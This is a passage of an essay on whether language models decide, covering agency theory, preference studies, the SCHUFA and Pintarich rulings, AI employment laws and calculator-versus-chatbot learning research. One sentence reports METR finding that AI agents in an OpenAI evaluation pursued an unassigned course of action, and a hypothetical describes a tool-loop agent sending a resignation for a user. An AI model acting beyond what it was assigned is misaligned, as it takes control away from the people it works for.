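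This account explains why an assistant can say it has made a decision when it hasn't. But it doesn't show that a model never commits to a choice. "Rabbit" was active before the model wrote any of the line, and the model uses its earlier internal activity when it produces later tokens. It could store an object for twenty questions in the same way. Experiments could test whether it does so in a particular game.

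A developer can also let the assistant write the object in a hidden note before the first question. Every later answer then depends on the note, so regenerating the last reply would normally give the same object. Written reasoning and the transcript of a tool loop can work the same way, giving an assistant a commitment it might not otherwise have had.

A language model's role-play can also have real effects. If a character in a tool loop "decides" to resign on the user's behalf and the harness sends the letter, the employer receives an actual resignation.

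### Preferences and wording

Choosing, as opposed to picking, requires a preference. In "Utility Engineering" (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, and checked whether a single scale of value could account for the answers. They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and modelled the chance that a model prefers x to y as

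P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ turns the gap between the outcomes, measured in standard deviations, into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has one of 0 and both variances are 0.5 (invented figures), the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Someone who prefers teaching to nursing, nursing to law and law to teaching would not fit any such scale. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' choices were surprisingly coherent, and more so in larger models.

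In "Randomness, Not Representation" (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested leading models on questions about cultural values and found that the answers varied widely with the format of the questions. The models also responded erratically to instructions to represent a particular culture.

The two results are compatible, because a model's answers could fit one scale when every question has the same form and another when the form changes. A forced choice also can't reveal indifference, because a model with no preference between two outcomes still has to name one.

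Settings outside the model affect the answers too, as Millière and Buckner note in their 2026 survey when they discuss attempts to measure a model's confidence by asking it the same thing many times. One such setting is the temperature T, which makes sampling more or less random by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose that a model gives "teaching" a probability of 0.8 and "nursing" 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of sampling "teaching" rises to

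0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94

and at a temperature of 2, it falls to about 0.67. The user can change how firm the preference looks without changing anything the model learned.

People's preferences also shift with wording. Patients find an operation more attractive if a doctor says 90% survive it than if she says 10% die. Deciding doesn't require lasting preferences either, since someone whose tastes change daily still decides what to eat each evening. But if a small change in the layout of a question reverses a model's answer, it is hard to attribute a preference to the model, because the layout explains the answer at least as well as any preference of the model's would.

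### Acting over many steps

A model with tools can carry out a long series of actions. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks that a system can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026, it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. To succeed at such tasks, a system has to notice when a step fails and try something else. It therefore pursues a goal at least in the sense that a homing torpedo does, with far more ways of reaching it.

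Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, proposes three minimum requirements for calling a system an agent. It must make lasting, measurable changes to its surroundings. It must pursue goals by planning and carrying out several steps, and adapt those goals to circumstances. It must also keep an up-to-date representation of its surroundings that persists between interactions. Systems that qualify can differ along five dimensions, including autonomy and the complexity of their goals.

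Bent's first requirement excludes basic chatbots, and the third excludes models that process each input separately. The thermostat also fails, because it doesn't plan. A tool loop can meet all three requirements, but only as a whole system, because the harness supplies the memory in a loop like Codex's. Bent avoids the word "agency", which carries more philosophical weight, so a system could be an agent by these requirements without deciding anything in a stricter sense.

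Rehak holds that AI systems only carry out purposes that others have set. He says agency also requires an internal representation of the situation, a possible alternative outcome, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. He says AI systems have no internal representations and attributes their unexpected behaviour to randomness or error.

The claim about representations is too strong. Millière and Buckner describe Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they changed the activity for one square, the model's next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board. But there is no evidence that the model plays out future moves to find the best one, so it may represent the board without using that representation to compare options.

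Rehak's claim about purposes is harder to refute, but it matters less to whether language models decide. METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation had pursued a course of action nobody had assigned. Rehak could answer that people had still set the task, but a person can decide how to carry out a task that someone else has set. An AI system that compares several ways to complete a task and selects one may also be deciding, even if people set the task.

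### All at once or one criterion at a time

Cappelen and Dever think it is a mistake to look for the parts of a mind separately. They begin with the everyday observation that ChatGPT answers questions. According to Millière and Buckner's summary, Cappelen and Dever then argue that answering a question can't be separated from the beliefs and intentions that make it a coherent act, so our reasons for saying that ChatGPT answers questions are also reasons for saying that it has beliefs and intentions. They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent.

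If answering requires stable beliefs, a critic can argue that a model doesn't really answer, because its apparent beliefs change with the wording of the question. Cappelen and Dever warn against treating poor performance as evidence that there is no mind. Children make things up and cry over imaginary friends, and nobody doubts that they have thoughts. This reply works well against a list of silly mistakes, but less well against the example of twenty questions. A child who forgets which animal she was thinking of did think of one, whereas the assistant may never have had an object in mind.

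Shanahan draws a more cautious conclusion from a similar everyday exchange. Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it's Burundi. A simple chatbot gives her the same answer. Bob knows that Alice will hear him, wants to tell her something, and could check his answer in a book or ask an expert. The chatbot has no such aim and no way to check. Shanahan argues that a bare model doesn't know anything about Africa just because it predicts "Burundi" as a likely next word, in the same way that predicting "little" after "Twinkle, twinkle" doesn't mean it knows a fact about stars.

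He considers it a category mistake to ascribe beliefs to the bare model, but not to a whole system built around one. In early 2023, he denied that simple chatbots had beliefs, but he did not rule out that some system based on a language model could have them. An assistant that can search the web, read a contract and run a calculation can now check claims in some of the ways that Bob could and the chatbot could not, though it may still have no wish to inform anyone.

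Shanahan observes that saying a watch "realises" something is harmless because nobody takes the word seriously enough to ask the watch to get it right next time. People do ask language models to get it right next time, and later answers in the same conversation often improve. This doesn't establish that the models have beliefs, but it does mean that "just a figure of speech" fits talk about models less well than talk about watches.

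We can ask whether a language model decides without settling whether it has every other mental ability. A user can test whether an assistant decides in Moor's broad sense by giving it three job offers and asking which to take. If it recommends the one with the best balance of pay and commuting time, she can change one salary and ask again. If its recommendation changes when a different offer has the best balance, across many cases and wordings, the assistant is comparing the offers in much the same way that a route planner compares routes.

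### The three systems compared

In this table, "arguable" means that the evidence is mixed or that the answer depends on how strictly one reads the criterion.

| Criterion | Bare model | Assistant | Assistant with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects a course of action | No | Arguable, since it selects advice | Yes |
| Compares options and selects one as a result | Arguable | Yes, on some tasks | Yes, on some tasks |
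| Settles what to do by forming an intention | No | Arguable | Arguable |
| Has stable preferences | No | Partly, within one format | Partly, within one format |
| Acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal | No | Only through a user | Yes |
| Has a goal of its own | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Meets Bent's requirements for an agent | No | Not if it is a basic chatbot | Yes, if it plans and keeps a record |

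The bare model fails most of these criteria because it selects nothing. It can compute a high probability for "rabbit", but a separate program draws the token. Some of the model's internal computation may still amount to comparing options, so the second row is marked "arguable".

Tools add most to a language model's ability to act and little to its ability to compare options. Formal tests for agency also give no simple answer for a model that uses tools in a loop. The model's parameters stay fixed while it works, but its behaviour changes as the transcript grows, so whether it adapts depends on whether we count the transcript as part of the system.

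The row about intentions is the hardest to settle. Suppose an assistant with tools writes in its transcript that it will book the 9.40 train and then tell the company when the user will arrive. It books the train, turns down a meeting that would clash with the journey, and reconsiders only when the railway cancels the service. The written plan then does much of what Bratman says an intention does. But if the harness drops the plan when it shortens the transcript, the assistant may book a different train on the next pass, whereas a person who loses her diary usually still remembers what she decided.

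## Who counts as the decision-maker in law and in organisations

A person or an office can count as the decision-maker because of its standing, which means the authority that the law or an organisation gives it. For example, when an assistant books a train ticket, the railway only needs to know whose booking it is to charge the user's card, whether or not the assistant formed an intention.

### Ability and power

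Moor rejected the objection that computers never make decisions and are only used by people to make them. He thought it confuses the ability to decide with the power to decide. Many people may be able to make the decisions that a US president makes, but only one person at a time has the power to make them, which comes from an election under the Constitution. People use the president to make decisions for them, but nobody concludes from this that the president decides nothing. Moor argued that a computer can likewise be a decision-maker when people delegate power to it.

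The comparison shows that being useful to others doesn't stop someone from deciding, but not that a computer can hold power as a president does. A president accepts the office, can refuse to sign a bill and has to answer to voters.

In Moor's layoff example, a spokesman credits the computer with a decision, although it has only ranked staff by seniority. The managers hold the power throughout, but the announcement hides this. A dismissed worker who believes it may look for a fault in the program, when she should be asking the managers why they chose 20% and seniority.

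Suppose the firm adopts a rule that everyone on the list leaves on Friday and no manager may change it. The ranking is then final. An organisation can therefore change how much depends on a program's output without changing the program. Two courts have had to rule on whether a machine's output was a decision, and both had to consider more than the machine itself.

### A credit score that was a decision

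SCHUFA is a private German company that tells lenders how creditworthy people are. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and uses the group's past behaviour to calculate, for example, how likely that person is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it unfavourable information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the actual decisions.

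The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, restricts automated decisions about people. It applies if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, nobody disputed that refusing credit is the type of decision the article covers, or that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. It was less clear whether a score counted as a decision.

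In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the CJEU held that calculating a person's credit score can itself be a decision under the GDPR. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The German court had found that a bank almost always refuses a consumer's loan application when the score is too low. The judges reasoned that because the score plays a determining role, calculating it is a decision that significantly affects the person.

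They also had a practical reason. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to give OQ this information and the bank generally wouldn't have it, so she couldn't get it from either of them.

After the ruling, a company may calculate such a score automatically only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or the law authorises it and protects the person's interests. The law firm Michalsons notes that the CJEU sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to determine whether German law authorises such scoring.

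A probability of repayment, like 391, is not a course of action, so a score isn't a decision even in Moor's narrow sense. The CJEU treated it as a decision because of what lenders did with it. Suppose that one bank refuses everyone whose score is below 90%, while another treats the score as one of a dozen things to discuss with the applicant. SCHUFA does the same calculation for both, but under the CJEU's reasoning the score is a decision only for the first bank's applicants. This is sensible in a rule that protects borrowers, but it doesn't support the idea that calculating is a way of deciding. The CJEU didn't treat the software as the decision-maker either, since the legal duties fall on SCHUFA.

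### A letter that was not a decision

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, concerned a tax debt of about A$1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest. In November 2014, Joseph Pintarich's accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. An officer named Celantano discussed the debt with both men, then keyed some details into a computer template for bulk letters. The system generated a letter and sent it before he had read it. The letter carried a Deputy Commissioner's name and stated that the tax office would accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, inclusive of interest, if paid by 30 January 2015.

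Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed the lump sum from his bank and paid it on time. The sum was $317,672 less than the debt on his statement. In 2016, the tax office waived only a very small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already decided in 2014 to waive nearly all of the interest and had no power to decide again.

Two of the three judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with him about the most natural reading of the letter but still ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive this interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of it. Celantano wrongly believed that he had no authority to waive so large a sum. He had reached no conclusion about the interest, so in their view nobody had decided to waive it, despite the letter.

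Their test came from a case about a refugee tribunal. A member of the tribunal had signed his ruling and handed it to the registry, and further submissions arrived later the same day. The dispute was over whether he could still reopen his conclusion, not whether he had reached one. The test thus combines the inner act of settling what to do, which philosophers such as Mele tend to require, with the step that one can't take back, which decision analysts such as Howard tend to require.

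The majority accepted that the test might not fit every case. In an earlier case, two organisations had applied to hold polo tournaments on the same Australian beach on the same day. The court held that by giving one a permit, the shire had also decided to refuse the other, whether or not anyone had considered refusing it.

Justice Kerr dissented. He agreed that a decision usually involves a mental process, but thought that this "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct was within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would regard the result as a decision. Celantano had full authority and was doing his job, so Kerr considered the letter a decision, whatever Celantano had meant it to say.

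Kerr compared the letter to one that an officer dictates, gets back with the wrong text and signs without checking. The agency couldn't disown that letter by pointing to what the officer had in mind. A court's order is also a decision even if it fails to express what the judge intended, though there are ways to correct it. But Kerr didn't think a letter counted as a decision just because it took an official form. People could safely ignore a tax demand issued by a dog catcher, for example.

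The majority conceded that the outcome might seem unfair and that people might feel less able to rely on official letters, but they thought such cases would be rare. Kerr doubted this because officials and automated systems increasingly depend on each other. He has the better argument about reliance, since someone who receives a letter can't see what its sender was thinking. The majority can point to the tax statute, which allows the Commissioner to waive this kind of interest only if "satisfied" of certain things, and a template can't be satisfied of anything.

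### Why the courts went in opposite directions

The CJEU and the Australian majority would probably each have reached the opposite result under the other's test. The CJEU treated OQ's score as a decision because of its significant effects, although nobody at SCHUFA had reached a conclusion about OQ. The score would fail the Australian test, which requires a mental process. The Australian majority found no decision in Pintarich's case, although a letter appeared to announce one. That letter affected whether he owed more than $300,000, so it would count as a decision if significant effects were enough.

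The rulings are legally compatible because the CJEU was interpreting a right that protects people from automated processing, while the Australian judges were asking whether an official had already used a power that he could use only once. But SCHUFA and the tax office both argued that their systems had produced an output without making a decision. An organisation can gain from that argument whenever a decision would bring duties, which is a reason not to treat its own description as conclusive.

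Courts and legislators have since dealt with parts of the problem. In February 2025 the CJEU held, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that a person is entitled to an explanation of how an automated procedure actually used her data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it.

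Australia's parliament can avoid the difficulty in *Pintarich* by writing a rule into a particular statute. Kerr cited section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which lets a computer program make decisions that stand as the agency's own. In late 2024 the government consulted on a more general framework for automated decisions.

### Where the rules put calculators

Lawmakers regulating automated decisions have to define which systems they mean without including every machine that computes. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. In February 2025, the European Commission issued non-binding guidelines that exclude several kinds of simple system, including ordinary spreadsheets and chess programs that look ahead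 and score positions with a preset formula, without learning from data.

On that approach, Samuel's checkers program would fall outside the AI Act if he had set its weights by hand, but would probably fall under it if the program had learned them from its games. Both versions decide in Moor's broad sense, so the legal boundary depends mainly on how a system got its procedure. A language model clearly falls under the Act, but that doesn't mean the EU has found that it decides.

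American rules more often exempt calculators by name. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, enforced since July 2023, has such an exemption, as did the AI law Colorado passed in 2024. Colorado's legislature postponed that law in 2025 before it took effect, so its text is a better guide to how lawmakers approached the problem than to what companies there must do now. California's privacy agency finished its rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses that already use it for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply.

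California also enacted a law on dismissals in September 2026. *SB 947* (CalMatters, 2026) defines an automated decision system as a computational process derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI, whose simplified output assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people.

| Rule | What brings a system under it | Position of calculators and spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|
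| EU AI Act | It infers how to generate its outputs | Ordinary ones fall outside, because they don't infer |
| New York City's hiring-tool law | Its score or recommendation substantially assists or replaces discretion in hiring or promotion | Both exempt, as examples of tools that don't do this |
| Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024 | It makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision | Both exempt unless they do this |
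| California's privacy rules | It uses personal information and replaces human decision-making | Both exempt if they don't do this |
| California's SB 947 | Its simplified output assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people | Calculators exempt without a condition, spreadsheets not mentioned |

Three of these exemptions depend on use. If a manager promotes whoever ranks first in a spreadsheet without considering anything else, the spreadsheet may lose its exemption under California's privacy rules, though nothing in it has changed. The CJEU reasoned similarly about scores. These rules exempt calculators because people normally use them for a step in their own reasoning, and the conditions address cases where people stop doing so.

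### Dismissal by software in California

From 1 July 2027, SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", will prohibit employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the decision, for example from personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

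National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that checks timecards and reports that an employee is chronically absent. If a reviewer finds from her file that she is on protected leave, the employer can't use the report to dismiss her.

The employer must also tell a dismissed employee that it relied primarily on a system and that a person corroborated the output, and it must tell her whom she can contact. She can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. In a case about sole or primary reliance, once someone shows that the employer used a system, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

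The act's definitions fit Moor's distinction well. They list "decisions" among what a system can generate, alongside scores and predictions, but all of these are only outputs for the employer to use or reject. The legislature therefore denied software the final decision without needing to deny that it can decide in some sense. While the bill was before the legislature, a statement from Sen. McNerney's office quoted the bill's author as saying that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around."

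One weakness is that the reviewer may corroborate an output with the same data that the system used. If the employer's records wrongly show that a cashier missed six shifts, the reviewer can confirm the software's output even though it is wrong. The act allows the reviewer to look at other evidence but doesn't require it.

The act is also narrower than the version Governor Newsom vetoed in 2025. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the earlier bill would have covered independent contractors as well as employees, and nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion. Newsom objected that it required notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", as Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. Another new Californian law, AB 1979, stops hospitals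 and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

Moor would have opposed making such rules a general principle. He considered the maxim that computers should never make decisions that people can't override, and imagined computers that drive cars far more safely than people do. If accidents rose sharply whenever passengers took over, there would be a strong moral case for not letting them. Dismissals are different, because a reviewer often has time to check and may have information that the system lacks. Whether a person should make the final decision therefore depends on whether they are likely to improve the result.

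### Who answers for the result

In 1979, the year of the IBM training slide, Moor argued that computers can be causally responsible for decisions but not legally or morally responsible, adding that "One cannot sue a computer." He did not accept the slide's conclusion that computers should therefore never make management decisions. In his view, people remain responsible for asking what a computer is competent to do, how that competence has been shown, and why the computer is better than a person in the particular situation. They have to keep asking after they install it, and he worried that economic pressure would make them stop.

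The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004) that sometimes nobody can be held responsible for what a machine does. We hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could understand and control it well enough. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can change its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator may be able to predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible, in the traditional sense, for some of the harm they do.

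A common reply is that people can control whether to use a machine even if they can't control what it does next. Suppose that software reviews the timecards of 10,000 employees each month and wrongly accuses 1% of them. The employer can't know in advance which employees the software will wrongly accuse, but it can expect about 100 false accusations a month. If the employer acts on every accusation without review, it is responsible for exposing all 10,000 employees to that risk.

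This reply closes much of the gap, but it works less well for a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect, since no one knowingly took that risk. It may then be unfair to blame anyone. The law can still make someone pay compensation, as it often makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product without proof of carelessness.

Another reply is that someone who approves an output without reviewing it has still made a decision. An official who approves 200 refusals in an hour spends an average of 18 seconds on each and may evaluate none of them. But she selected a course of action, had the authority to do so, and could have looked more closely. The approvals remain hers rather than the computer's, whatever led her to accept its outputs unchecked.

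Someone who approves something without reading it decides only what they know they are approving. The official knows that she is refusing applications, even if she doesn't know why the program recommended it, so she does decide to refuse them. *Pintarich* is consistent with this. Celantano sent a letter without checking it and didn't know that it said anything about waiving interest. The majority found that he had made no decision about the interest, but accepted that he had decided to give Pintarich more time to pay.

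The official's approval can also count as her decision for one purpose and as an automated decision for another. Her employer can discipline her for carelessness because the refusals were hers. Under a rule like the British one, an applicant can argue that no human was meaningfully involved and claim the protections for automated decisions. If approval without review always counted as human involvement, an organisation could avoid providing those protections by paying someone to approve every decision without reviewing it.

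### Whether standing needs ability

Something can have standing without any ability to decide. A coin settles who kicks off because the captains have agreed to be bound by it. Only the president can sign a bill, even if the president is incompetent and another citizen would do the job better. Celantano had the authority to waive all the interest even when he was sure that he didn't.

Some decision-making roles, though, involve duties that a coin couldn't carry out. When the GDPR permits an automated decision because of a contract or consent, the person affected can at least demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. Whoever hears her must be able to take in a new fact and reach a different conclusion because of it. California's privacy rules similarly require a human reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information,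 and have the authority to change the decision.

A language model might have some of the ability this requires. If OQ wrote that one of the entries belonged to another woman with the same name, a model could read her letter, compare the two records and recommend a different result. It couldn't pay her compensation or be fined for ignoring her, because the law doesn't let a program own money or be held liable, however well it weighs evidence. Companies can own property and pay damages because legislators and courts gave them that standing, although they can act only through people.

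Legislators could in principle give programs a similar standing, but section 66 of the Australian business names act only treats a decision made by a program as the agency's decision. A trader whose business name the program rejects can take the matter up with the agency without first having to show that the program weighed anything.

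## Relying on a calculator and relying on a language model: errors, checking and skill

People with the authority to decide often rely on a machine's output. A shopkeeper orders 391 boxes because his calculator displayed 391, and an official refuses a claim because a program flagged it. How well this works depends on how often the machine is wrong, whether the person would notice, and whether they could still do the task without it. Experiments with calculators and language models partly answer all three questions.

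### "A calculator for words"

Willison (2023), in *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a "calculator for words"*, offered the comparison as advice to users. He thought too many people were using ChatGPT as a search engine, although a model can't retain every fact in its training text and will produce an answer whether or not it has the facts. He suggested pasting the facts in and having the model work on them, for example by summarising an essay. Even this wasn't completely safe, because Willison had found that Bing and Bard, the Microsoft and Google assistants of the time, added invented details to answers that should have come entirely from their search results.

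Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, uses the phrase differently. According to Rodriguez Louro (2025), in *Generative AI is not a 'calculator for words'*, he compares the alarm about ChatGPT to the old fear that calculators would end mathematical education. Willison's advice about which tasks to give a model could be good even if Altman's prediction about how well schools will adapt is wrong.

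One reader, Andy Baio, pointed out that a calculator, unlike a language model, always gives the same answer to the same input, and Willison accepted this. But repeatability is of little use by itself, since the Sinclair calculator repeated its wrong answers too.

Anthony Bucci raises a more serious objection, which Willison also quotes. A calculator has a well-defined set of uses and an interface whose behaviour people understand, whereas chatbots have "an open-ended set of unspecified use cases". Someone who knows what a calculator is for also knows roughly when to trust it. A user can't tell from a chat window that asking for a summary of a contract she has pasted in is safer than asking about local parking rules. *Is the 'Calculator for Words' analogy useful for communicating about LLMs?* (2024) reaches a similar view, that the phrase discourages people from using a model as a search engine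 but gives them little idea of how to use it well.

Rodriguez Louro objects that calculators don't invent facts, persuade people, favour mainstream English or offer to run anyone's life. She also mentions the workers in Kenya who sifted through traumatising material for a dollar or two an hour so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT. That is a serious complaint about how OpenAI built ChatGPT, but it isn't relevant to whether a user can rely on an answer.

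Public Accountant's *Actually, AI is a 'word calculator'* defends the phrase in a narrower sense, because generative AI tools, at their core, calculate with words. This is true, but it is little help in deciding how far to trust them. Weather forecasts are also calculated, and people trust next Saturday's forecast less than they trust a sum.

### Three stages of a problem

*The calculator analogy* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) divides tool-assisted learning into three stages. The student supplies an input, the tool transforms it, and the student interprets and checks the output. A calculator takes over only the middle stage, but a language model can take over all three.

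Suppose a pupil has this problem for homework. A school is taking 150 pupils and 12 teachers on a trip, in coaches that seat 52 people and cost £390 each. Only the pupils pay. How many coaches does the school need, and how much does each pupil pay?

If she uses a calculator, she first has to realise that the teachers need seats too, so the sum is 162 ÷ 52. The display shows 3.1153846. Ordinary rounding would give 3, but three coaches hold only 156 people, so she has to round up to 4. Four coaches cost £1,560, which she divides by 150, not 162, to get £10.40. If she had forgotten the teachers, the calculator would have worked out 150 ÷ 52 just as accurately, and she would have booked three coaches and left six people behind.

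With a language model, she can paste in the whole problem and copy out "4 coaches, £10.40 each", along with the working. She doesn't have to notice the teachers, choose an operation or make sense of a decimal. She could also ask the model for only the division, or for a hint, so she partly controls how many stages it takes over.

A model may also fill in what a question leaves out. Jackson (2025), in *LLMs are not calculators*, considers this very useful in programming. For example, a model writing code for a social media site will correctly assume that if Ann is Bob's friend, Bob is Ann's. But models often fill gaps incorrectly. If the homework problem hadn't mentioned who pays, a model might have divided the cost by 162 and answered £9.63, which would be correct arithmetic based on a guess. A pupil with a calculator would have had to ask herself who pays, while one who pasted the problem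 into a model might not notice that it didn't say.

Voinea and colleagues acknowledge that a student with a calculator can get help with the other two stages from a friend. Some simple programs also take over the first stage. A mortgage calculator on a bank's website asks for the loan amount, the interest rate and the number of years, then applies a formula that the customer may never have seen. But it does this for only one kind of problem, while a language model does it for almost any problem that someone can type.

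### What happened when pupils used calculators

In the 1970s, some teachers feared that calculators would leave children unable to count if the batteries died. Researchers have since run enough studies to combine them in meta-analyses, which pool the results of many separate studies. To put different tests on one scale, they calculate an effect size for each study:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

where M₁ is the average score of the pupils who used calculators, M₂ is the average of those who didn't, and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. If the averages are 62 and 60 and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is 0.2, which researchers usually call small.

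In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart published the first large meta-analysis of calculator use in schools. Pupils of average ability who used calculators generally did better at both computation and problem solving, even though pupils in many of the studies took the tests without calculators. The exception was fourth grade (about age nine or ten), where average pupils who had used calculators did slightly worse at computation, though better at problem solving.

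*Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) updated this work with 53 studies from 1984 to 2000. When pupils could use calculators in the test, computation and problem solving both improved at every grade and ability level. When they couldn't, problem solving still improved in all grades, and low-ability pupils and average high-school students improved at computation. Average pupils up to eighth grade and high-ability pupils in all grades were no better or worse at computation than others.

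Voinea and colleagues report that the average effects across these two meta-analyses and two later ones were small to moderate and mostly positive. Pupils gained most when teachers designed lessons around the calculator, and less when they used it only for drills or checking answers.

These results are reassuring about calculators in schools that also teach arithmetic, but they are weaker evidence about people who stop doing arithmetic altogether. Ellington found too little data to conclude how well pupils retained their skills, and could not analyse whether pupils transferred them to new kinds of problem.

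### Practising with a language model

Voinea and colleagues also summarise four meta-analyses of language models in education, which found moderate to large gains in achievement. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on calculators, although the results look better. Most of the studies lasted only weeks and did not test students again later. They differed so much in how they used the models and measured the results that it is hard to separate the effect of the model from that of the teaching. And if students can use a model in the final task, a higher score may only reflect how well the model does the task, rather than any improvement in the students' own skill.

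Hamsa Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the model away. "Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning" (2025) describes their experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics in class. One group had only the usual books and notes. A second could also use a chat assistant based on GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. A third used the same model with extra instructions that included material from teachers and told it to give hints instead of answers.

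During practice, the second group scored 48% higher than the first, and the third group 127% higher. All the students then took an exam without an assistant. The second group scored 17% lower than the first, which had never had an assistant, and the third group did about as well as the first.

This result is a problem for Altman's comparison. Pupils who had used calculators generally did no worse than others when tested without them, but those who had used the plain chat assistant did worse when tested without it. The studies covered different lessons and periods, so the contrast isn't exact. But the second and third groups used the same model and only the group with the plain assistant did worse, so the harm can't come simply from relying on something that decides, even if GPT-4 does decide. It seems to come from getting answers in place of practice.

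Studies of adults have had similar results. In "How AI Impacts Skill Formation" (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn to use an unfamiliar code library, half of them with an assistant based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. Programmers who used the assistant to get explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code. In "AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance" (2026), Grace Liu and colleagues report that after only about ten minutes with an assistant, people who then had to work without it solved fewer problems and gave up more often.

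Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 or GPT-4o did, but that wouldn't necessarily help these learners. A pupil who copies a correct solution to the coach problem has still not practised solving it. A better model might make things worse, because it would give her less reason to work through the problem herself.

Some of the evidence is positive. Voinea and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which students who revised AI-generated drafts showed stronger critical thinking than students who wrote their papers on their own. Another study found that students who brainstormed with a model came up with a broader range of ideas at first but struggled to develop them in depth without further guidance.

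Jackson thinks people can lose the ability to multiply 23 by 17 and get along perfectly well, but that they would struggle if they couldn't express themselves in full sentences, especially if writing is part of how we think. He also considers that the critics of calculators may have been right, and that losing any basic skill could have consequences nobody can foresee. But a language model may help someone with dyslexia express ideas she already has.

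### Machines that give wrong answers on purpose

People can also be harmed by accepting a wrong answer. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, tested this with an on-screen calculator they had programmed to show wrong answers to some problems. They counted a student as suspicious of the calculator if she typed in the whole problem at least twice, or if she saw the wrong answer but entered the right one.

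In the first study, the calculator added 15% to two of six answers. In the second, it added 120% and made two errors of other kinds. Percentages of students include only those who used the calculator for the problem.

| Problem | Correct answer | Displayed answer | Suspicious students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 − 1,942, first study | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12, first study | 563.83 | 648 | 8 of 109 (7%) |
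| 1,994 − 1,942, second study | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12, second study | 563.83 | About 1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) |
| −9 × −7, second study | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9, second study | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) |

Some students got the first problem as a bare subtraction, and others as a question about the age of a grandmother born in 1942. When the calculator's errors were larger, students who got problems about real situations were more likely to become suspicious. An answer of 114 is hard to believe as a woman's age, but not as the result of a bare subtraction. Students who were better with numbers noticed more errors, though they used the calculator just as often.

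In a third study, LaCour and colleagues offered the best performers a chance to win a gift card. The students did better on the mathematics questions overall but were no more suspicious of the calculator. Of its users, 53 of 96 were suspicious on the subtraction and 28 of 94 were suspicious on the division.

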